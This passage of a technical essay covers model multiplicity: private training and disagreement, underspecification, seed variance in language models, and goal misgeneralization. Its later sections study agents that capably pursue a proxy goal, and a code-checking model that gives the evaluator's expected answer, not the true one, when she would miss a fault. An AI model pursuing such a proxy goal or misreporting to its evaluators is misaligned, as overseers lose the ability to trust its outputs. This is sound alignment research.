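where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. They measure disagreement as 4p(1 − p), which is 0 when all the noisy models agree and 1 when they split evenly. If w·x/|x| = 1 and σ = 0.5, about 98% of the models approve her and the disagreement is 0.09. If σ = 2, only 69% approve her and it is 0.85.

They found the same pattern with other private methods on four medical and lending data sets and one image data set. For each medical or lending data set, they trained 5,000 models at each level of privacy, changing only the random seed. One record described a 56-year-old patient with a malignant tumour. At the weakest privacy level, most models classified the tumour correctly, with a disagreement of about 0.55. At the strongest level, 58% classified it as malignant and 42% as benign.

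Kulynych and colleagues found that disagreement depended on the privacy level even among models of similar accuracy, using artificial data. The lower accuracy usually seen in private models therefore did not fully explain their extra disagreement. Among models within about one percentage point of the best accuracy, disagreement on some cases could rise from 0 to 0.8 as the privacy level changed. Making private training more accurate would therefore not always make its decisions more consistent.

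This kind of privacy does not enlarge the Rashomon set. The data, model class and loss stay the same, so the same models fall within any given tolerance. The added noise spreads the results of training over more of those models, and over some that are too inaccurate to belong to the set. A lender cannot simply train several private models and keep the accurate ones, because using private data to choose among them weakens the privacy guarantee unless the choice is made with a special procedure.

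### What shrinks the set

Parikh lists several conditions under which statistical multiplicity is small: a sample that is large relative to the complexity of the model class, little noise, and a class that contains the process that generated the data. The set of good models also tends to be small when outcomes follow a complicated rule without noise, because simple models then cannot match the accuracy of complex ones.

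Wide margins between classes, as in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, reduce disagreement among good models. If the best model makes no errors, any model within one percentage point of its accuracy can contradict it on at most 1% of the cases. But wide margins can also increase the number of good models. If nobody in the lender's records earns between $30,000 and $60,000, everyone below that range defaulted and everyone above it repaid, then any cutoff within the range fits the records perfectly. A wider gap allows more of these cutoffs, and they can disagree more about a future applicant whose income falls inside it.

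Restricting the model class can make the set of good models smaller or larger. Suppose the lender requires that a higher income never lowers an applicant's chance of approval. If that matches how people really repay, the requirement removes models that did well by luck and keeps the best one. If it doesn't, the requirement may exclude the best model and leave many others that are about equally wrong. The lender usually has to decide whether to impose it without knowing which is true.

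## Equal test scores, different behaviour on new data

Income cutoffs that fit the lender's records equally well can still disagree about a new applicant whose income falls in a gap in those records. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022, first released in 2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues argue that the same problem explains many failures of much larger systems. They call a pipeline, meaning the full procedure for training and validating a model, underspecified if it can return many distinct models that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

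Underspecification is a property of a training procedure, while a Rashomon set is defined for a class of models. If there are more cases than features and no feature is redundant, least squares returns the same coefficients every time it runs on the same data, even when many other sets of coefficients fit well enough to be in the Rashomon set. Neural network training starts from random weights, so it can return a different good model on each run.

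### Structural failure

Dermatologists often mark suspicious moles with surgical ink before photographing them. A network that learns from these photographs may treat the ink as a sign of cancer, and it will then make mistakes in a clinic where nobody marks the moles.

This is a structural failure if the best predictor on the training distribution must rely on the ink. Any network that ignores the ink then loses some accuracy on held-out photographs, so networks retrained with new random seeds all tend to fail in the same way. To fix this, the developer has to change the data or accept a lower test score.

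The failure is due to underspecification if a network can ignore the ink without losing accuracy, perhaps because the shape and colour of a mole already provide all the information the ink does. In that case, some of the equally accurate networks will use the ink and others won't, and the random seed may determine which kind the developer gets. She could avoid the failure by choosing a network that ignores the ink, but she can't identify one by testing on the held-out photographs.

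Whether a failure counts as structural or as underspecification depends on the tolerance. Suppose the best network that ignores the ink is 0.2 percentage points less accurate than the best network overall. The failure is structural if the tolerance is zero, but with a tolerance of one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains both kinds of network, and a developer willing to lose 0.2 points of accuracy can treat the problem as underspecification.

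### Retraining as a test

To check for underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues train a model several times, changing only something that should not matter, such as the random seed. They confirm that the models have nearly the same held-out score, then compare them on stress tests, which probe behaviour that the held-out data do not test. A stress test can score the models separately on subgroups, such as patients with different skin types. It can use shifted data, such as blurred photographs or images from another hospital. It can also change one feature of a case, for example by erasing the ink, to check whether the prediction changes.

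They then check that the models differ substantially more on the stress test than on the held-out data, and that held-out scores do not predict stress-test performance. They also check that the spread reflects systematic differences in the models' behaviour, since a small stress test can produce a spread by chance.

Finding no spread between training runs proves much less than finding some, because a few runs reach only a few of the good models, and even those may differ on a stress test that nobody tried.

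### An epidemic with two forecasts

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the problem with a standard model of an epidemic. It divides a population of N people into S who can still catch the disease, I who are infected and R who have recovered:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

Here β (beta) is the number of people an infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible, and D is the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation becomes dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I. Infections therefore grow exponentially:

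I(t) ≈ I(0)e^((β − 1/D)t)

Early counts of infected people determine only the difference β − 1/D. This difference is 0.2 when β = 0.4 and D = 5 (0.4 − 0.2) and also when β = 0.3 and D = 10 (0.3 − 0.1), so in both cases the number of infected people doubles about every three and a half days.

The forecasts separate later, as the disease runs out of people to infect. Infections peak when dI/dt = 0, which happens when S = N/(βD). Dividing the second equation by the first gives dI/dS = −1 + N/(βDS). Integrating this from the start of the epidemic, when S ≈ N and I ≈ 0, gives the share of people who are infected at the peak:

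I/N = 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD)

| | β = 0.4, D = 5 | β = 0.3, D = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily growth rate at the start | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Daily growth rate once 1% have caught the disease | 0.196 | 0.197 |
| Daily growth rate once half have caught it | 0 | 0.050 |
| Share infected at the peak | 15% | 30% |
| Share who ever catch it | 80% | 94% |

If a health service planned for the first forecast and the second came true, it would face twice as many patients at the peak as it had planned for. More precise counts of early infections would barely help, because the two growth rates are almost equal even after 1% of people have caught the disease. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on which value of D the fitting program started from.

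This is underspecification rather than a structural failure, because the true values of β and D fit the early data as well as any others. Data on recovery times would quickly resolve the ambiguity. Doctors could estimate D by following a group of patients, because about a fifth of infected people recover each day if D = 5, but only a tenth do if D = 10.

### A shift aimed at one model

The epidemic model has only two unknown numbers. To study underspecification in something closer to a neural network, D'Amour and colleagues analysed a regression on random features:

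f(x) = Σⱼ τⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x)

Each unit j has fixed random weights wⱼ, and training fits only the coefficients τⱼ. When there are more units than training cases, many sets of coefficients fit perfectly, and the algorithm picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. The result still depends on the random weights.

Two independent draws of the weights gave models with practically the same risk (expected squared error) on the training distribution. The researchers then added a small fixed vector to every input, choosing its direction to increase one model's risk. That model's risk tripled, while the other's barely changed.

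A rough argument explains why. For each model there is a direction in which moving the inputs increases its errors most, and this direction depends partly on the random weights. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a shift along one model's worst direction moves the inputs very little along the other's. (The two models learn from the same data, so their errors are not completely unrelated.)

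The result proves that models with equal training risk can differ greatly, but it doesn't show how often ordinary changes in the data will reveal those differences. The researchers used full knowledge of one model's weights to choose this shift. A shift in an arbitrary direction would usually harm that model less and affect the two models more evenly.

### A thousand genetic risk scores

A genetic risk score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so a score can use one variant in place of a neighbour with little loss of accuracy. But the variants that are inherited together can differ between populations, so two scores that are about equally accurate in one population may differ in accuracy in another.

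D'Amour and colleagues used this to build 1,000 scores for predicting pressure inside the eye, a risk factor for glaucoma. For each score, they picked one variant at random from every cluster and fitted the score to data from British participants in UK Biobank, a large health study. They then measured how well each score predicted eye pressure among other British participants and among non-British participants. The rank correlation between the two accuracies was 0.135. If the accuracies follow a roughly bell-shaped pattern, the better of two scores among British participants was also better among non-British participants about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

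But the correlation would probably have been low even between two groups of British participants, because nearly tied scores can swap ranks by chance. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, found this with image classifiers. He trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and split the test set in half. The top quarter of networks on one half were on average only 0.02 percentage points more accurate than the others on the second half. Low correlation alone therefore doesn't show that the genetic scores suit some populations better than others, though it does mean that a clinic with non-British patients would gain little by choosing the score with the best British results.

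### Fifty image classifiers

D'Amour and colleagues also trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The copies differed only in their random seed. They averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of just 0.11 percentage points. The researchers then tested them on corrupted versions of the same images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects seen from odd angles and in unexpected places.

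Jordan found that when training runs to completion, a network's errors on different images are almost independent across random seeds. If they were fully independent, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs would be at most √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is average accuracy and n is the number of images. A larger spread suggests that some networks are genuinely better at the task than others. The last column below applies this formula with 50,000 images for ImageNet and its corrupted versions, and about 18,600 for ObjectNet.

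| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Maximum if errors are independent (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 0.18 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 0.13 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 0.13 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 0.22 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 0.32 |

The networks clearly differ on pixelated images, where the spread is about 13 times the maximum that independent errors would produce. Their differences on ObjectNet could be due to chance. Jordan likewise found little real variation in quality on ordinary test data, but considerable variation when the test distribution differed from the training distribution.

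The 50 networks were equally accurate on ObjectNet, but two of them gave different answers for about half of its images, compared with about 16% of the ordinary ones. Most of this increase probably comes from the networks being wrong more often, since the disagreement rate was about two thirds of the error rate on both sets.

### Repeated runs of language models

Researchers have since repeated this kind of experiment with language models, which are newer than image classifiers like ResNet-50. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a large collection of text. Its loss is low when it gives a high probability to the tokens that come next.

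van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared 50 pretraining runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed determined the starting weights and how the training program shuffled and divided the text. For a given size, average accuracy on multiple-choice questions was generally stable. The models agreed much less about individual questions. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

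κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On two sets of science questions, κ was about 0.5 at the end of training. For questions with four equally popular answers, that means two runs chose the same answer about 62% of the time.

Agreement had been higher, at about 0.7, much earlier in training, when the models were just beginning to give non-random answers, and it fell as they became more accurate. Two of the 410-million-parameter runs had unusual accuracy, which the researchers traced to sudden spikes in the training loss. Those runs do not illustrate underspecification, because an ordinary check of the loss or accuracy would catch them.

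Somewhat larger models can have less stable benchmark scores. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using eight seeds. Accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly between seeds, even when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights changed. Perplexity, a measure based on the loss, stayed relatively stable. A developer who compared only perplexity would have judged these models nearly equivalent.

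Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models assign to every possible next token. They used five of the ten seeds at each PolyPythias size and measured how far apart two models were with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities match exactly. They found four phases:

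| Training steps | What the models were learning | Similarity between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | Very little, with nearly equal probabilities for all tokens | Almost unchanged |
| 16–256 | How common each token is | Rose sharply |
| 256–2,000 | How to use the preceding text | Fell sharply |
| After 2,000 | How to use it better | Rose slowly, mainly in larger models |

The loss fell throughout, including in the third phase. If the models fit the true distribution of text perfectly, they would all agree, much as two classifiers that make no errors always agree. While their fit is imperfect, each model can move closer to the true distribution and still move further from the other models.

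### Fine-tuning and further training

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on a smaller set of examples of the task they want it to do. This is called fine-tuning. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. Here are five of their results:

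| Task | Average accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Answers that differed between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 94.5% | 0.16 | 3% |
| Are these two questions duplicates? (QQP) | 92.0% | 0.07 | 4% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 85.1% | 0.24 | 5% |
| Does a word have the same meaning in two sentences? (WiC) | 68.4% | 2.8 | 21% |
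| Which is the more likely cause or effect? (COPA) | 73.2% | 12.8 | 32% |

On the first three tasks, the accuracies were almost equal and a few per cent of the answers changed. Answers changed far more often on the last task, but the runs on that task were not equally good, so the result is weak evidence of underspecification.

Zhou and colleagues also highlight MRPC, the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, as an example of accuracy staying stable while the answers change. They report an average accuracy of 90%, but say that two runs were both correct on only 52% of the cases. These figures cannot both be right, because two models that are each wrong on about 10% of the cases must both be correct on at least 80%.

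Seeds can also affect tendencies that accuracy scores do not measure. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned models with several seeds and tested them for cognitive biases like those psychologists study in people. Bias scores varied somewhat more between seeds than scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. For some biases, the score was near zero with certain seeds and much higher with others. Averages over several seeds were more informative and correlated strongly with the biases of the original fine-tuned model.

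Two models can behave alike and then respond differently to the same further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained model with about a billion parameters. They trained each copy on 500 million more tokens from a different source, including ordinary web text, mathematics, and safety text containing harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. They then fine-tuned all six copies in the same way to refuse harmful requests. Afterwards, the copies scored within about one percentage point of one another on refusals, following instructions and general ability.

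Next, the researchers trained each copy to favour the better response in each of the same 60,000 pairs. This made the models refuse fewer harmful requests. The share refused fell by 32 percentage points for the model that had last seen web text, but by only 24 for the one that had last seen safety text. On one of the three sets of requests, the falls were 52 and 36 points. The other four sources gave little or no protection compared with web text, and the safety text helped only if it came last.

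This experiment varied the training text, which is a larger change than the new random seeds in the retraining test of D'Amour and colleagues. The result is still a reason not to treat models with equal scores as interchangeable. The effect almost disappeared when the final text amounted to only a few hundredths of a per cent of all the earlier training. A test that Lu and colleagues did not run might have distinguished the models before the last stage of training.

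### When larger models agree

Fehlauer and colleagues found that the larger models they studied became more alike in the last phase of training, while the smallest finished about as far apart as they had started. The models came to agree on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but they differed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they were less alike at the end of training than at the beginning.

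The largest of these models had 410 million parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. Repeating a pretraining run ten times costs ten times as much, so evidence about large models is scarce. The biggest set of repeated runs that van der Wal and colleagues mention has ten models with 7 billion parameters.

To reduce the training needed, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, took existing Qwen2.5 models, replaced part of their last layers with random weights, and trained them again. They did this with 80 seeds, using a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, the models with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups. One group scored close to zero because its models did not answer in the required format. The other scored at least 25%, the rate expected from guessing. The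 models with 1.5 billion parameters had all learned the format, and all scored around the guessing rate or higher.

In a second experiment, small models learned to turn English statements into questions, and more capacity did not make them agree. The task requires moving a helping verb to the front, so that "The dog will sleep" becomes "Will the dog sleep?" A model could learn a linear rule, which moves the first helping verb in the sentence, or a hierarchical rule, which moves the main clause's helping verb. Both rules gave the right answer for every training question. They conflict on sentences such as "The dog that can bark will sleep", which the linear rule turns into "Can the dog that bark will sleep?" and the hierarchical rule turns into "Will the dog that can bark sleep?"

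Zhao and colleagues again used 80 seeds for each setting and tested the models on sentences where the rules conflict. A model that always uses the hierarchical rule scores 100%, and one that always uses the linear rule scores 0%. Models with three layers mostly scored around 70%, so they applied neither rule consistently. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0%, so the larger models were individually more consistent in which rule they followed but did not all follow the same one.

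This suggests that extra capacity makes models behave more alike when one solution fits the training data better and small models struggle to find it, but need not do so when two solutions fit equally well. The training data also included statements whose grammar encouraged either the hierarchical rule or the linear one. Increasing the share that encouraged the hierarchical rule made models more likely to learn it, but even when all the statements did, some seeds produced models that followed the linear rule.

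## Goals that training cannot tell apart

The six-layer models in Zhao and colleagues' second experiment learned different rules for turning statements into questions, although both rules fitted every training question. An agent's training can likewise fit more than one goal. Suppose designers train a simulated mouse in mazes with different layouts, and give it a reward of 1 when it reaches a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese is almost always in the top-left corner. The mouse learns to run straight to the cheese, even in mazes it has never seen. Then the designers put the cheese somewhere else. If the mouse learned to look for cheese, it will still find it, but if it learned to go to the top-left corner, it will run there instead, as skilfully as before.

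This example comes from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025). An earlier version of the maze had the cheese in the upper-right corner.

### A capable agent with the wrong goal

The earlier maze example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022). They say goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward. In their terms, the reward used in training is the intended objective (for the mouse, reaching the cheese), and the reward the agent appears to optimize is the behavioural objective (reaching the corner).

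To decide whether a policy is pursuing a goal at all, they compare two explanations of the paths it takes. Either it is an agent that optimizes some reward R, or it is a "device" that follows some rule d, which need not serve any goal. The two explanations give a path τ (tau) these probabilities:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × prior(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × prior(d)

The sums run over all rewards and rules the analyst considers. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and its paths are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation.

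Suppose the mouse passes ten junctions on its way to the corner, with two ways to turn at each. If a device is equally likely to make any combination of turns, the path has a probability of 1 in 1,024. If an agent always takes the shortest route to its goal, and the goal is equally likely to be any of 100 squares, the probability is 1 in 100. The path is therefore about ten times more probable under the agent explanation. This result depends on the analyst's assumptions, because with 10,000 possible goals the path would be more probable under the device explanation.

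Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a definition that covers any learning system and needs no priors. They call a model's behaviour consistent with a goal in some setting if the model performs the corresponding task well there without further tuning. The same behaviour can be consistent with several goals, and the model does not have to represent any of them internally. If the cheese is always in the corner, the mouse's behaviour is consistent with both reaching the cheese and reaching the corner. If the cheese is in the middle of the maze and the mouse runs to the corner, its behaviour is consistent only with reaching the corner.

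Unlike Langosco and colleagues, Shah and colleagues require that the model be capable of the intended goal in the new setting. They provisionally count a model as capable if it could learn to do the task well with little tuning compared with learning it from scratch. Suppose the cheese lies across a pool of water, and the mouse, which has never learned to swim, goes to the corner. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, this could be goal misgeneralization, because the mouse acts in a goal-directed way and earns no reward. Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability, because the mouse could not have reached the cheese even if that had been its goal.

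Neither definition covers a mouse that gets stuck against a wall because someone has turned its view upside down. Langosco and colleagues consider this kind of failure less dangerous, because an incompetent agent may cause accidents, but a capable one with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states.

The designers wanted the mouse to find cheese and rewarded it for finding cheese, so their reward was not at fault. Shah and colleagues attribute the failure to feedback that was correct but underspecified, meaning that more than one goal was consistent with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise separates goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, in which a developer or user gives a model a goal that is an imperfect proxy for the intended one. It would have been misspecification if the designers had rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner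 because they had no way to detect cheese.

### From good policies to the goals behind them

In symbols, the Rashomon set of policies is

P(ε) = {π in F : V(π) ≥ V(best) − ε}

Here V(π) is the expected return of policy π in training, and F is the class of policies under consideration. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, use a definition of this kind, and let F be anything from all policies to those that one training pipeline can produce. (Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, use "Rashomon set" differently, for policies that behave identically in an environment but work differently inside.)

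With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 for cheese 20 steps away contributes 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, to the return. A mouse that makes a four-step detour gets about 0.79. If ε is 0.05, a mouse that always loses this 0.03 still belongs to P(ε).

The set also contains policies with no recognizable goal. A mouse could go straight to the cheese in every training maze, run in circles in all other mazes, and still get a perfect training return. Shihab and colleagues point out the same problem with their own method. They compare policies by how often each state-action pair occurs, and this comparison cannot identify what a policy would do in states it never reaches.

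To bring in goals, we need a second set, made up of objectives:

G(ε) = {R′ : every policy that maximizes R′ in training belongs to P(ε)}

An objective R′ belongs to G(ε) if any agent that pursues it optimally in training earns a near-optimal return under the intended reward. The intended reward always belongs to G(ε). "Reach the top-left corner" also belongs if the cheese is there often enough in training.

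The word "every" excludes the objective that gives no reward for anything. All policies maximize that objective, including one that sits still, so it would belong to the set if the definition required only one good policy. An agent with this objective may do anything, including exactly what an agent that wants cheese would do. Amin and Singh (2016) study how to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and they note that no number of experiments can rule this objective out.

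If the designers know only that a policy belongs to P(ε), they cannot predict anything about its behaviour in mazes outside training. They can predict more if the mouse pursues the same R′ everywhere, because R′ then also determines which behaviour is best in new mazes. Goal misgeneralization is possible when G(ε) contains an objective that leads a competent mouse away from the cheese in new mazes, and F contains a policy that pursues that objective there.

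### Which goals are really different

Anyone counting the objectives in G(ε) first has to group together the ones that always lead to the same behaviour. For example, raising the reward for the cheese from 1 to 2 doubles every return but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Counting these two objectives separately would be as misleading as counting a neural network again each time two of its hidden units swap places.

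Amin and Singh call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every possible environment with the same states. In their setting, the reward depends only on which state the agent reaches. Multiplying all the values of a reward function by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which policies are optimal. To compare two reward functions, we can subtract each function's smallest value from all its values and divide by its range, which turns (1, 2, 3, 4) into (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). The two functions are equivalent exactly when the results are the same.

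Adding a constant is harmless only because their tasks never end. Suppose instead that reaching the cheese ends the episode, and the designers add a reward of 0.02 for every step before that. With a discount factor of 0.99, going straight to cheese 20 steps away gives a return of about 1.18, while wandering forever gives 2, so the best policy is to avoid the cheese.

If the reward can also depend on the action and on the state that follows, more rewards turn out to be equivalent. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue the changes that leave different kinds of behaviour the same. The best-known is potential shaping, which the designers could use to encourage the mouse as it gets closer to the cheese. They give each state s a number Φ(s), which must be zero in any state that ends the task.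 Whenever the mouse moves from s to s′, they add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to its reward. Over a whole path, the additions come to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

because the first part of each bracket cancels the second part of the next. The total depends only on where the mouse starts, so the change raises or lowers the return of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy is still the best.

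Other objectives really are different, but only in situations that training never offered. Here are some that the designers might consider if the cheese were in the top-left corner of every training maze and none of those mazes contained water:

| Reward | Best behaviour in training | Best behaviour in new mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for reaching the cheese | Go to the corner | Go to the cheese |
| 2 for reaching the cheese | Go to the corner | Go to the cheese |
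| 1 for reaching the cheese, plus potential shaping | Go to the corner | Go to the cheese |
| 1 for reaching the top-left corner | Go to the corner | Go to the corner |
| 1 for reaching the cheese and 5 for entering water | Go to the corner | Go to any water nearby |
| Nothing | Anything | Anything |

Amin and Singh call these two kinds of ambiguity representational and experimental unidentifiability. Representational unidentifiability means that we cannot tell a reward of 1 for the cheese from a reward of 2. It can never be removed, but it is superficial because the two rewards are the same incentive in different units. Amin and Singh also include a reward of zero everywhere in this category. Experimental unidentifiability means that we cannot tell whether the goal is the cheese or the corner because the available mazes do not separate them. A different maze may resolve this, but more runs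 through the same mazes will not.

In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest route to square x. It may value only x, or it may also value y a little and pass through it whenever a shortest route to x allows. An observer can find out which by moving the walls. In one rearranged maze, the agent's choices show that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is no more than 4 steps away.

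Amin and Singh used simulated agents on 10-by-10 grids to test how much an agent's behavior in a single maze reveals about its reward. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Even the best single-maze method they tried was wrong about some square's reward by more than 5 on average. They also prove that an experimenter who could freely rearrange the environment would need very few experiments, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that watching two agents with the same reward but different discount rates can also narrow down the reward. These results assume that the agent has one fixed reward and pursues it optimally in every environment, which designers cannot assume of a trained network.

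A new environment can distinguish between two objectives even if everything in it also appeared in training. Suppose that pulling a lever sends the mouse to a red room or a blue room with equal probability. One objective gives a reward of 1 in either room, and another gives 2 in the red room and 0 in the blue room. Pulling the lever gives an average reward of 1 under both objectives, so the mouse's behaviour in training does not show which one it is pursuing. If the lever in the new environment always leads to the blue room, pulling it gives a reward of 1 under the first objective and 0 under the second.

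Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an action in some situation leads to different places in the new environment than in training, or to the same places with different probabilities, then an objective can match the true reward on average in training and still give that action any value in the new environment. The result holds only if the reward can depend on where the action leads.

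### When training never separates the goals

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, work out what follows when two goals match perfectly in training. They treat an agent as a map from distributions of situations to policies. An agent is robustly capable on a set of distributions if its policy for each one is optimal.

Let U be the utility function that the developers use in training, and Ũ some other utility function. Friedl and colleagues define two relations between them:

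- The training environment is ambiguous between U and Ũ if, on every training distribution, both have exactly the same optimal policies. They call this goal-environment ambiguity.
- Ũ substantially diverges from U if, on some distribution, every policy that is optimal for Ũ is very bad for U. (They do not put a number on "very".)

If the cheese is in the corner of every training maze, an agent can do equally well in training by seeking the cheese or the corner. The two goals lead to different behavior in mazes where the cheese is far from the corner.

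Their lemma concerns a training strategy that may return any agent that is robustly capable on the training distributions. If training is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, this strategy may return an agent that misgeneralizes. The proof uses an agent that is optimal for Ũ on every distribution, such as a mouse that always takes the shortest route to the corner. Because of the ambiguity, its policies on the training distributions are also optimal for U, so it counts as capable there and the strategy may return it. On the distribution where the goals diverge, it is still optimal for Ũ but very bad for U.

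The proof is this short because the assumption about the training strategy already contains most of the conclusion. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may return either one. An algorithm that would always return the cheese-seeking mouse still counts as indifferent if the developers have no way of knowing that. The lemma therefore shows only that developers cannot rule out getting the corner-seeking mouse, even if the algorithm would never return it.

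Friedl and colleagues mainly study whether a model answers questions honestly, and one of their examples is a model that checks computer code. A human engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and the developers train the model on her labels. They hope it will find faults too subtle for her to notice. If all her labels in the training data are right, the model will score perfectly whether it has learned to give the true label or the label she would give. The two goals conflict only on code with a fault that she would miss. A model with the first goal reports the fault, and a model with the second says that the code is correct.

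The mouse's designers can separate their two goals by moving the cheese. This is harder for the code developers, who would need true labels for the code that the engineer misjudges. Adding that code with her own labels would make things worse, because a model would then have to repeat her mistakes to get the best score. In the terms of D'Amour and colleagues, this would turn a failure due to underspecification into a structural one. Friedl and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent will give the evaluator's answer instead of the true one.

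### When training rarely separates the goals

A single training maze can end perfect ambiguity. If its cheese is in the middle, a mouse that always goes to the corner no longer gets the best possible return, and the lemma no longer applies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues handle this case by assuming that training finds some policy whose expected return is within a tolerance ε of the best. The designers do not choose ε the way a lender sets a tolerance for comparing rules. It arises because training has limited computing power and usually stops short of the optimum.

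In this setting, a level is one situation, such as a particular maze with the cheese in a given place. The policy's input includes the level, and every return lies between 0 and 1. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal has a return under the intended goal that is more than C below the best possible.

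A maze with the cheese in the top-left corner is non-distinguishing. So is a maze where the cheese lies on the only route to that corner, because a mouse heading for the corner picks it up on the way. A maze with two equally short routes to the corner and cheese on only one of them is distinguishing, because the mouse may take the other route and miss the cheese.

The definition is deliberately one-sided. When the cheese lies on the only route to the corner, a mouse that stops once it has eaten acts optimally for the cheese goal but fails the corner goal. The two goals therefore don't have the same optimal policies, which Friedl and colleagues would require. Yet training in this maze gives a mouse no reason to stop going to the corner.

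Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β the larger share in deployment, with all other levels non-distinguishing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove in their first theorem that if α ≤ ε, some policy comes within ε of the best training return but pursues the proxy goal optimally in deployment. There, its return on the intended goal is more than βC below the best possible.

The proof builds this policy one level at a time, which is possible because the policy can see the level. In each C-distinguishing level, it follows a behaviour that is optimal for the proxy goal and loses more than C under the intended one. The definition guarantees that such a behaviour exists. In every other level, it follows any behaviour that is optimal for the proxy goal, and loses nothing. Since no return is above 1 or below 0, it cannot lose more than 1 in any level. Its expected losses are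 therefore

loss in training ≤ α × 1 + (1 − α) × 0 = α ≤ ε

loss in deployment > β × C + (1 − β) × 0 = βC

Suppose the cheese lies away from the corner in 2% of the training mazes and 90% of the deployment mazes. Suppose also that every such maze is distinguishing with C = 0.8, and that the tolerance is 0.05.

| | Share of distinguishing mazes | Loss in each of them | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
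| Training | 2% | at most 1 | at most 0.02 |
| Deployment | 90% | more than 0.8 | more than 0.72 |

The corner-seeking mouse loses at most 0.02 in training, within the tolerance of 0.05, so it counts as near-optimal. In deployment it loses more than 0.72 out of a possible return of 1.

More thorough training could exclude this mouse. It loses more than 0.8 in each distinguishing maze, and therefore more than 0.016 in training as a whole, so it would drop out of P(ε) if the tolerance fell to 0.016. When the cheese is in the corner of every training maze, the mouse loses nothing, and no improvement in optimization can exclude it. (Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that a different training objective, minimax regret, rules out large losses of this kind.)

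The condition α ≤ ε is sufficient but not necessary, because it is based on the worst case, in which the mouse loses all of the possible return in each distinguishing training maze. If the mouse lost only half of the possible return in each, it would stay within a tolerance of 0.05 as long as such mazes made up no more than 10% of training.

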